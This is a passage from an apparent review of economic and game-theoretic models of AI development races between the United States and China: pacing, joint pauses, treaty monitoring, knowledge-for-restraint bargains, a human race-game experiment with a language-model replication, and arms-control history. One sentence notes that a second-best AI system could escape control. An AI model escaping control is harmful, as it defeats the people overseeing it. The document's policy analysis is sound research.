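In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from that point on. If the rival would keep racing, the leader would earn about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing from the start, so it never slows down.

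Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both boundaries fall to a fifth of their former level, because developers give up much less by keeping to the safe pace.

### What pacing does to the gap

Under the pacing strategy, whichever developer is behind races at full speed. The leader chooses its best response, which may be to race a little further and then pause until either its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves with it at speed g while the follower closes the remaining gap. Once the developers are level and the threshold has caught up with them, both move with it.

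Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold, six months of full-speed work ahead of the follower, and g is 0.5. The follower catches up after a year, just as it does when only the leader halves its speed, but then it slows down too, because going further would put both in danger. The catch-up argument therefore holds in full here, without any cheating or exchange of knowledge, but the follower does not take the lead.

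In this model, the follower has no reason to hold back earlier because only the stronger system creates danger. That assumption is doubtful for real AI because a second-best system can still escape control or help someone carry out an attack. Gan treats each country's AI as a separate source of danger. If the follower's progress is dangerous, racing to catch up adds a risk that Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

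The leader does not always accept the loss of its lead. When safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too long an exposure to danger, so the leader never stops racing and the gap stays the same. Developers can also show restraint by taking turns to advance. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some parameter values, two developers that start level can both earn more this way than by keeping a steady pace together.

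The model's players are firms that maximise profit, and Fudenberg and Koh only suggest, in a footnote, that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government might care far more about relative gains than a firm, which would mean a β close to α. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the lower boundary then falls almost to zero, because two powers that care mainly about their relative position lose little by slowing down together. This applies to powers that start level. A leader that values its lead would still have to give it up under the pacing strategy.

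### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag of L months between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival developer cannot see it. If both developers have promised to keep to speed g, where full speed is 1 unit a month, and one secretly races at full speed, it gains 1 − g units on its rival every month. By the time the rival notices, it leads by L(1 − g). With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, that lead is worth three months of full-speed work. The lead then persists because the rival can match the cheat's speed but not exceed it.

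The same arithmetic has different consequences when one side starts ahead. Suppose two powers four units apart agree to keep the same pace, and a breakout again goes undetected for six months. If the leader cheats, its lead grows to seven units, whereas a follower that cheats cuts the gap to one unit and is still behind when the leader finds out.

At low risk, pacing fails even with a very short lag. At high risk, above the upper boundary, it survives any lag because a party that cheated would endanger itself. At intermediate risk, if the hazard can never rise above the upper boundary, pacing lasts only if the lag stays below a limit. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives a limit of 0.61 units of time for a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. The units don't correspond to calendar time, but in this example a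 hazard one third smaller reduces the limit to about a seventh of its length.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from revealing their internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the independent AI testing organisation METR, inside each company. An evaluator could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a company's progress without making its models public.

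### When faster monitoring backfires

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates the case for transparency. In its model, each developer advances at full speed until it stops permanently. Danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. Each side therefore needs to detect the other's stop rather than a breakout.

If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, the stronger one never passes the point where the extra risk of going further outweighs the gain, even against a rival that has stopped. Two identical developers may stop at this ceiling together, but they may also stop at different times below it, because the second to stop can benefit from going further. They would then end up with a permanent gap, even though they started level and neither broke a promise.

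If developers are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, each can end up racing forever because the other does, which makes disaster certain. A developer that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps going. In one example, this outcome is possible when a stop takes more than 15 units of time to detect on average, though outcomes in which both stop also remain possible.

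Fudenberg and Koh then make each developer unsure whether its rival is rational, and would stop if the other did, or would never stop. When each puts the odds of a rational rival at only 0.09 to 1, they can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the news takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. Each developer then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. If the news arrives even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival follows quickly.

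This result depends on stops being permanent and on developers fearing that their rival may never stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where developers can resume at any time and know that their rival is rational, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. Governments fall somewhere between these cases. A country can restart a paused programme, though perhaps slowly, and its officials may well doubt that the other side would ever stop.

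### A follower that learns from the leader

Diffusion, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out, is central to a single-author preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output.

Gan writes the follower's monthly progress as

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B),

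where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a_B, grows as the follower acquires more compute (the factor e^(γt)), and speeds up as better AI helps with the research (the ratio of φ values). The part after it is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

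Because diffusion is proportional to the gap, it fades as the gap closes. With Gan's fitted rate of 0.106 a month, diffusion alone would halve the gap in about 6.5 months and halve it again in the next 6.5, but it would never close it completely. The follower has to cover the last stretch with its own research. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

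T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

A follower that had been keeping pace and got 80 percent of its progress from diffusion would take about twice as long as its original lag to catch up.

Gan's main example covers a hypothetical future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted.

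The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, along with the 18-month period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The 81 percent is the diffusion share that makes the assumed lag and catch-up time consistent. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lag with the same 12-month catch-up time would imply a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent. Forecasts of when Chinese models will reach today's American level can't show whether these assumptions are right, because the American laboratories have not stopped development.

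The result also depends heavily on compute. In another version, the follower starts six months behind, has as much research capacity as the leader and learns nothing through diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

### Restraint by one side

In Gan's main example, a leader that halts alone can stay ahead for 12 months. If it only slows down, it keeps some lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader halves its speed and all speeds are otherwise constant, the gap levels off at about 39 percent of its original size with Gan's diffusion share.

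In Gan's full model, the leader can keep its lead even if it progresses very slowly. The follower's own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Progress grows with the square root of research compute, so the leader could stay ahead by putting 0.86 percent of its compute into research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the follower would then be right behind, and the leader would have almost no time to respond to any surprise.

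Policy can lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better protection of research secrets, adds 2.9 months. Gan does not estimate either policy's cost or feasibility.

A rule that binds only the leader can make the leader's AI safer and still increase the total danger. In Gan's simulations, if the follower is ignored, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower is racing, the chance that either side's AI causes a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent under the same limit. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower, whose programme is less careful, almost catches up.

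Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so the follower does not deliberately speed up or slow down in response to the leader. Gan's companion paper about laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), lets rivals respond. When one laboratory slows to the pace that would suit them all, the others slow part of the way towards it. If powers behaved similarly, a leader that slowed down alone would lose less of its lead than the fixed programme implies. However, Gan notes that this response depends on how the commercial prize is structured.

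The companion paper also suggests that sharing knowledge can weaken the motive to race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In the model, laboratories would then slow to the pace of a common rule, which would lengthen the 18-month period to 69 months. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

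### Why time runs out during a joint pause

When both powers pause research, the gap stays the same, but in Gan's model their compute still doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes research two years into the pause has far more compute than one that does so on the first day, so it needs less time to catch up with the paused leader.

The table shows the first two years of a 36-month pause in Gan's example. The calendar lag grows, as it does in any freeze.

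| Month of pause | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time after a secret restart | Cost of deterring a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6 months | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | Unchanged | 12 months | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | Unchanged | 18 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | Unchanged | 24 months | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | Unchanged | 30 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After two years, the lag is five times as long as at the start, but the catch-up time has fallen by more than half. The catch-up time matters more for an agreement that might fail.

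The last column comes from a game in which each government decides whether to keep the agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1. A breakout that the rival fails to answer in time is worth 3.2 to the side that cheats. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts development and both sides return to the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which makes monitoring more expensive. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each side than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

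| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
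| Follower has as much research capacity as the leader and no diffusion | Never |

The game stops applying at month 31.8 because so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. This cutoff does not represent a breakdown of cooperation.

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes the research does not make the follower's AI more capable. If it did, a secret programme could catch up sooner, and some or all of the extra time would disappear.

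The game sets a low standard for deterrence. At a 32 percent chance of detection, about two in three breakouts would still succeed, and at the start of the pause inspectors would take 31 months on average to find one. To keep a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent or less, a government would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start, more than three times the value of cooperation. Gan's cost also covers only resources, leaving out the risk that inspections expose military secrets, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see as a reason arms control is so rare.

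Whether a breakout succeeds also depends on how success is defined. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But it then has nobody to learn from, and the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after its scheduled restart. If success means reaching that level first, the follower's breakout fails in this example.

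### Plan A and the choice of inputs

Gan's practical target is Plan A, a staged agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026. As Gan describes it, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, they would pause frontier development until 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited facilities, and research would become transparent.

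Month 18.9 falls less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. This doesn't mean that Plan A would collapse in 2036, because Gan's example pauses AI at an earlier stage of development than Plan A does, and the model doesn't cover the six years before the pause, when transparent research could narrow the gap. If the two powers were level by 2035, the outcome would depend on how large a secret lead would have to be to become decisive. Gan finds that cooperation between equals cannot begin if a lead worth six months of full-speed work is decisive, but can last until month 12.4 if it takes a lead worth 12 months.

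A treaty could also keep catch-up time from shrinking. It shrinks only because compute keeps growing, and Gan assumes no agreement affects that growth. But inspectors who count chips to verify a pause could also enforce a limit on the number of chips. Under such a limit, a secret programme in year five would start with no more compute than one in year one.

The largest problem is the level of danger the game assumes. Gan gives a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and mutual restraint 10 percent, but the main scenario in the same paper implies 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a full 36-month joint pause. With the main scenario's figures, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than resume racing, so the follower can cheat without fearing a response. Cooperation becomes possible only in month 6.1, when safety research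 has made a race more survivable, and it ends in month 10.4. In a milder scenario, in which development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation ends almost immediately because restraint brings too little benefit to justify the monitoring. The finding that cooperation eventually ends is therefore much more reliable than any of the dates.

### Whether a wide gap helps or hinders a pause

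Gan finds that an agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has nearly as much compute as the leader, because there is less time to respond. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone suffers a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is more like slower, fully safe development than a complete stop.

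Both states pause if both fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. At intermediate levels of fear, two evenly matched states may each be willing to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the follower races, because a likely winner has more to lose from a catastrophe than a likely loser.

This effect can be strong in their model. Suppose the winner takes everything and uncertainty is moderate (σ = 0.2). Two evenly matched states can both pause if each considers a catastrophe at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning, it would still pause, but the follower would join only if it considered a catastrophe at least 2.1 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

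The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues rely mostly on open letters, opinion polls, and summits and official measures up to 2025 to argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. None of this evidence shows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

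Gan's model has the same effect if the leader's advantage also improves its chances in an open race. Gan normally gives each side half the control that such a race would decide. If the leader's share rises to 55 percent, the last month of cooperation falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to 2.9. A wide gap therefore gives the leader more time to catch a violation, but it also leaves the follower with less to gain from the agreement and more reason to cheat.

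McGuire hopes that a longer American lead would make Beijing comply, but he considers only the first of these effects. Gan does not link the two effects, so the model can't show which is stronger. Roussel and colleagues' formulas show that the follower's reluctance depends on how much the loser forfeits. If the losing state kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the follower with a 12 percent chance of winning would join a pause once it considered a catastrophe about 1.2 times, instead of 2.1 times, as bad as a safe victory is good.

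## Models and experiments on trading knowledge for restraint

In the joint pauses modeled so far, a follower's only reward for restraint is a lower risk of catastrophe. In *The IAEA Solution*, the political scientists Stafford and Trager (2022) study an agreement in which the follower gives up a dangerous line of research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. This is a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and several of its results come from computed examples rather than general proofs.

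### The bargain step by step

Two states play a game over many periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts with more. Each period has three steps.

1. Each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research yields a new unit with a fixed probability, the same for both states, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both.
2. Any discovery that goes beyond the leading state's knowledge may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then collects a prize in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
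3. The state with more knowledge decides how much of the difference to hand over.

The leader earns α each period from a unit of knowledge that only it has. Once the follower has the unit too, each earns α/2, so sharing halves the leader's earnings from it. The follower can use shared knowledge without any risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older unit of knowledge, unless the discovery turns out to be transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower ever does research, both return to racing permanently. No outside authority has to enforce the bargain, because the leader keeps sharing to prevent the follower from racing, and the follower stays out of the race because racing would end its free supply of knowledge.

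### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier is transformative AI. The loser of the race loses 4 per period and the winner gains 1. The bargain then works only if the follower is exactly two units behind. The table, calculated from the model's rules, shows why. Its values are the sum of all future gains and losses, discounted by 5 percent per period and expressed in multiples of the cost of one period of research.

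| Gap in units | Follower's chance of winning an open race | Follower's value: bargain or race | Leader's value after a discovery: share, or keep it and race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | Follower races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | Leader stops sharing |

The bargain has a negative value for the follower because it expects to lose the final prize. A follower one unit behind would rather race because its chance of winning is good enough. A follower three units behind would gladly accept the bargain, but it threatens the leader too little for the leader to want one. Even at two units, the leader gains only about 3 percent by keeping its word, so a small error in judging the follower's strength could end the agreement.

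This narrow range depends on a large prize. If the loser loses 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has less to fear from a race. The range also depends on the value of ordinary advances, because a distant follower gives up without any deal if they bring little, and no gap is suitable if they bring too much. McGuire's view that a wider gap makes an agreement more likely therefore fits the follower's side of this example but not the leader's.

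### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

The leader could pay the follower not to do research. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments fail because the leader's knowledge keeps growing while the follower's does not, so the follower's threat to race weakens with every discovery. Eventually the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, the arrangement collapses on the first day.

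Sharing knowledge avoids this because each transfer keeps the follower as close to the leader as before. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works but cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away. In some other cases, only cash works. They also mention letting the follower use the leader's AI over the internet without learning how it works. This would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the leader could switch the service off, unless the follower had distilled the model by then.

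The argument assumes that a follower which has done no research for years can resume at its old speed. This is doubtful, because much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which fades when teams break up. The follower's threat could therefore weaken under a knowledge deal as well. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might allow the follower to do research in neighbouring areas, which would keep its teams in practice but also make secret work on the forbidden technology easier.

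They also test the bargain under poor monitoring, in a version where the follower can do research in secret. If the research goes badly, the follower still receives the leader's knowledge and falls no further behind. If it goes well, the follower may reach transformative AI first. The leader learns of the cheating only if an accident reveals it. For some parameter values the follower would cheat, so no deal is possible. For others, the cost of research and the risk of accidents are enough to deter cheating, even without inspections.

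In the other version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit at regular intervals. The gap varies with the leader's luck in making discoveries. If the leader goes long enough without one, it has nothing left to share, and the deal collapses even though neither side cheated.

### What the bargain does to the gap

The gap in shared knowledge stays constant under the basic bargain. It would also stay constant on average in an open race, because both states do research at the same speed. Under the bargain, the shared knowledge replaces the follower's own research, so sharing does not narrow the gap. The catch-up argument depends on the follower continuing its own research while receiving knowledge, which the bargain forbids.

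But if the follower would have given up without the bargain, the leader would have pulled away by 0.4 units per period at the example's rate of discovery, or ten units over the 25 periods that transformative AI takes to arrive on average. The bargain keeps the gap at its starting size, so in this case the gap is narrower than it would have been without the bargain.

The bargain widens the gap as far as possible in the technology that the follower gives up. A follower two units behind goes from a 24 percent chance of reaching the breakthrough first to no chance. The leader continues at full speed, so the bargain makes accidents rarer but does little to delay the breakthrough. To the Chinese strategists who see arms control as a way to protect the strong, this would look like being compensated for accepting a permanent disadvantage.

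Real knowledge doesn't come in units, so Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. With a rolling six-month delay, the follower would stay six months behind, but the gap in knowledge would grow if the leader sped up, even if the leader kept to the deal. A follower that expects the leader to speed up should therefore prefer milestones.

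The model also leaves out diffusion, so the follower can get the leader's knowledge only through the bargain. The more a follower can learn without an agreement, the less restraint a leader can get in exchange for the knowledge it has left to offer.

### When catching up lowers the danger

Narrowing the gap, through sharing or otherwise, may make the race safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, examines this with a model in which two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level each period. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

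Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both sides. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how bad a state considers its rival's victory. A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a state will certainly lose unless it deploys now, and has one attempt, which brings victory with probability w and disaster with probability d. It gains by trying if

e(w + d) > d.

In an example where w + d is 20 percent, a follower that is behind tries only if e is above 0.55, because it has to use technology it barely understands, with a disaster risk of 11 percent. Once it has caught up, it can field something equally powerful with a risk of 1 percent, so it tries if e is above 0.05. A bitter rival with e at 0.7 tries in both cases, so catching up cuts the disaster risk from 11 percent to 1 percent. A milder rival with e at 0.3 tries only after it has caught up, so catching up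 raises the risk from zero to 1 percent.

In the full model, the leader also acts and both states can wait for safer knowledge. This shifts the thresholds, but the same two patterns appear. Catching up lowers the shared risk if enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology already has a fair chance of winning. It raises the risk if enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance. Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing in the model's terms, so we can't tell from the model which pattern would apply to them. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the result as a reason to shrink or widen gaps between great powers. Reducing enmity is the safer course in their model, because it never raises the risk.

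### How shared safety research can backfire

In the same model, exchanging safety research could make states less cautious by lowering the risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if an attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on caution, where neither deploys while one is behind and both use the weaker, safer version if they draw level.

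Now suppose that shared research cuts the risk from an all-out attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent. Each attempt becomes safer, but both states now make one, so the chance that the race ends in disaster rises in this example from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. This assumes that the states settle on the safest stable outcome.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it cuts the risk substantially. The case for waiting is weaker between bitter rivals, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, and then any safety improvement helps. The argument concerns decisions about deployment, so it does not apply to a laboratory that has already released its best model.

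### Telling a rival where it stands

States can also tell each other how advanced they are without explaining how they got there. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the effect on danger. In their model, each state has a research capacity x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so every bit of safety costs performance. If one state leads by k in performance, it wins with probability

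1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With m at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning, and with m at 8 it gives 69 percent. Only the winner deploys the technology, and it does so without disaster with probability s.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states learn each other's capacity, those that turn out to be far apart in capacity compete less, while those that turn out to be close cut safety to win. The table shows the model's solutions for three known leads, with m set to 8 and a rival's victory valued halfway between winning and a disaster.

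| Lead in research capacity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Lead in performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.2% |

A leader that knows it is well ahead trades part of its advantage for safety. If neither state knew even its own capacity, both would choose the same level of safety, and a lead of 1 in capacity would remain a lead of 1 in performance. If both know their capacities, the lead in performance shrinks to 0.63. Information about capacity can therefore narrow the gap between the two powers' systems even when the follower learns nothing about how to build a better one.

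Sharing technology would instead raise the follower's research capacity and move the pair up the table. In this example, a transfer that removed a lead of 1 would raise the chance of disaster from 0.2 percent to 50 percent. This is the reverse of the bitter-rival case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a follower can gamble on an immediate win whatever the leader's position. In this model, with m at 8, a distant follower almost never gets that chance.

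Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is less risky when capacities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads are very decisive. That exception matters for Fudenberg and Koh's advice that developers reveal their internal progress. It may not apply yet because, as Stafford and Trager point out, nobody knows exactly what transformative AI requires, so a small lead cannot guarantee victory. Public tests already show roughly where American and Chinese models stand, so an agreement would add information mainly about unreleased systems.

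The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described falls between these two kinds of sharing, because testing methods can reveal something about technology as well as positions, while test scores reveal only positions.

### A race game with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race game online. They recruited 471 participants, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, 44 percent of whom were South African. Each participant played a company that chose safe or unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved the company forward 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a safe choice, and also earned more that round.

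The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

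Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the share was 64 percent. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

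The rules may explain the first failure, because raising the maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 percent barely weakens the incentive to make one unsafe choice. Against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win outright. That choice carries a setback risk of about 7 percent under the lower maximum and 10 percent under the higher one. The expected payoff is around 100 points in both cases, compared with 59 if both players stay safe and split the prize.

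The title's claim comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is fragile because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) if the calculation accounts for each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. After rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, being ahead was associated with more unsafe choices. A simpler calculation that averages over all situations shows no clear effect of falling behind.

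The evidence for imitation is much stronger. In the simpler calculation, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This finding was also unplanned, and the design can't prove that one choice caused the next. It suggests that visible violations of a safety rule could spread even when neither party is ahead.

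The experiment provides little direct evidence about governments. Its players were anonymous individuals with a few pounds at stake, and none could negotiate, inspect a rival or share knowledge, so it does not test Stafford and Trager's bargain. The setback also hurt only the winner, so players who were behind could take risks without being harmed unless they caught up. A government that causes an AI disaster would suffer from it even while behind. The game may therefore exaggerate how willing a lagging government would be to take risks.

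### The same game with language models

The two researchers then joined a larger team that repeated the game with AI systems as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
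| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two percentage points of the human average, but the model did not play like a human. People responded mainly to their opponent's last move, while the model's choices followed no clear pattern.

Falling behind also had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the researchers told it to play a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

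It is also unclear how well the language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 percent of tests. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. These results are weaker evidence than the human experiment for how Washington or Beijing would behave in a race, because changing one sentence of the instructions can reverse them.

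## Arms control treaties and the balance between rivals

Arms control shows how governments behaved when they agreed or refused to limit weapons they cared about. The table compares five treaties and one failed proposal. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the 1920s.

| Agreement | Leader beforehand | Form of the rule | Balance between the parties | Cheats and outsiders |
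|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with the only atomic bombs | Dangerous nuclear work passes to a UN authority in stages | No agreement; American monopoly ended in 1949 | No rule to break |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States, ahead of Japan | Fixed ratio of capital ships | Steady in capital ships; Japan gained in cruisers | Small violations; no strong outsider |
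| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States overall, Soviet Union in the largest bombs | Ban on nuclear tests except underground | Little change | France and China kept testing in the open air |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet Union in land-based launchers, United States in warheads | Freeze on launchers, tight limit on missile defences | Soviet Union caught up in multiple warheads | One admitted Soviet violation, with little effect |
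| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear; the United States had renounced its weapons in 1969 | Ban without inspections | Secret Soviet lead | Soviet Union gained weapons but little wider advantage |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, by 1,846 missiles to 846 | Elimination of a class of missiles | Level at zero | China was free to build such missiles |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) details the plan, which came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. A United Nations authority would own all nuclear raw materials and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while states kept peaceful research and power stations. The authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no country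 would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages and continue its own programme until the authority existed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the committee had left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the results and then abandoned the process after giving up very little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected at the time that Moscow's only bargaining chips were American ignorance of its uranium and technical progress, both of which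 Baruch wanted revealed before deciding whether to go ahead.

The Baruch Plan's effect on the gap would have depended on how many of its stages were completed. If the parties had completed them all, neither would have had atomic bombs. If they had stopped after the survey, the United States would have kept its monopoly and known much more about the Soviet programme. The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States. It called for the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months, kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. The United States would have disarmed, while a secret Soviet programme could have continued.

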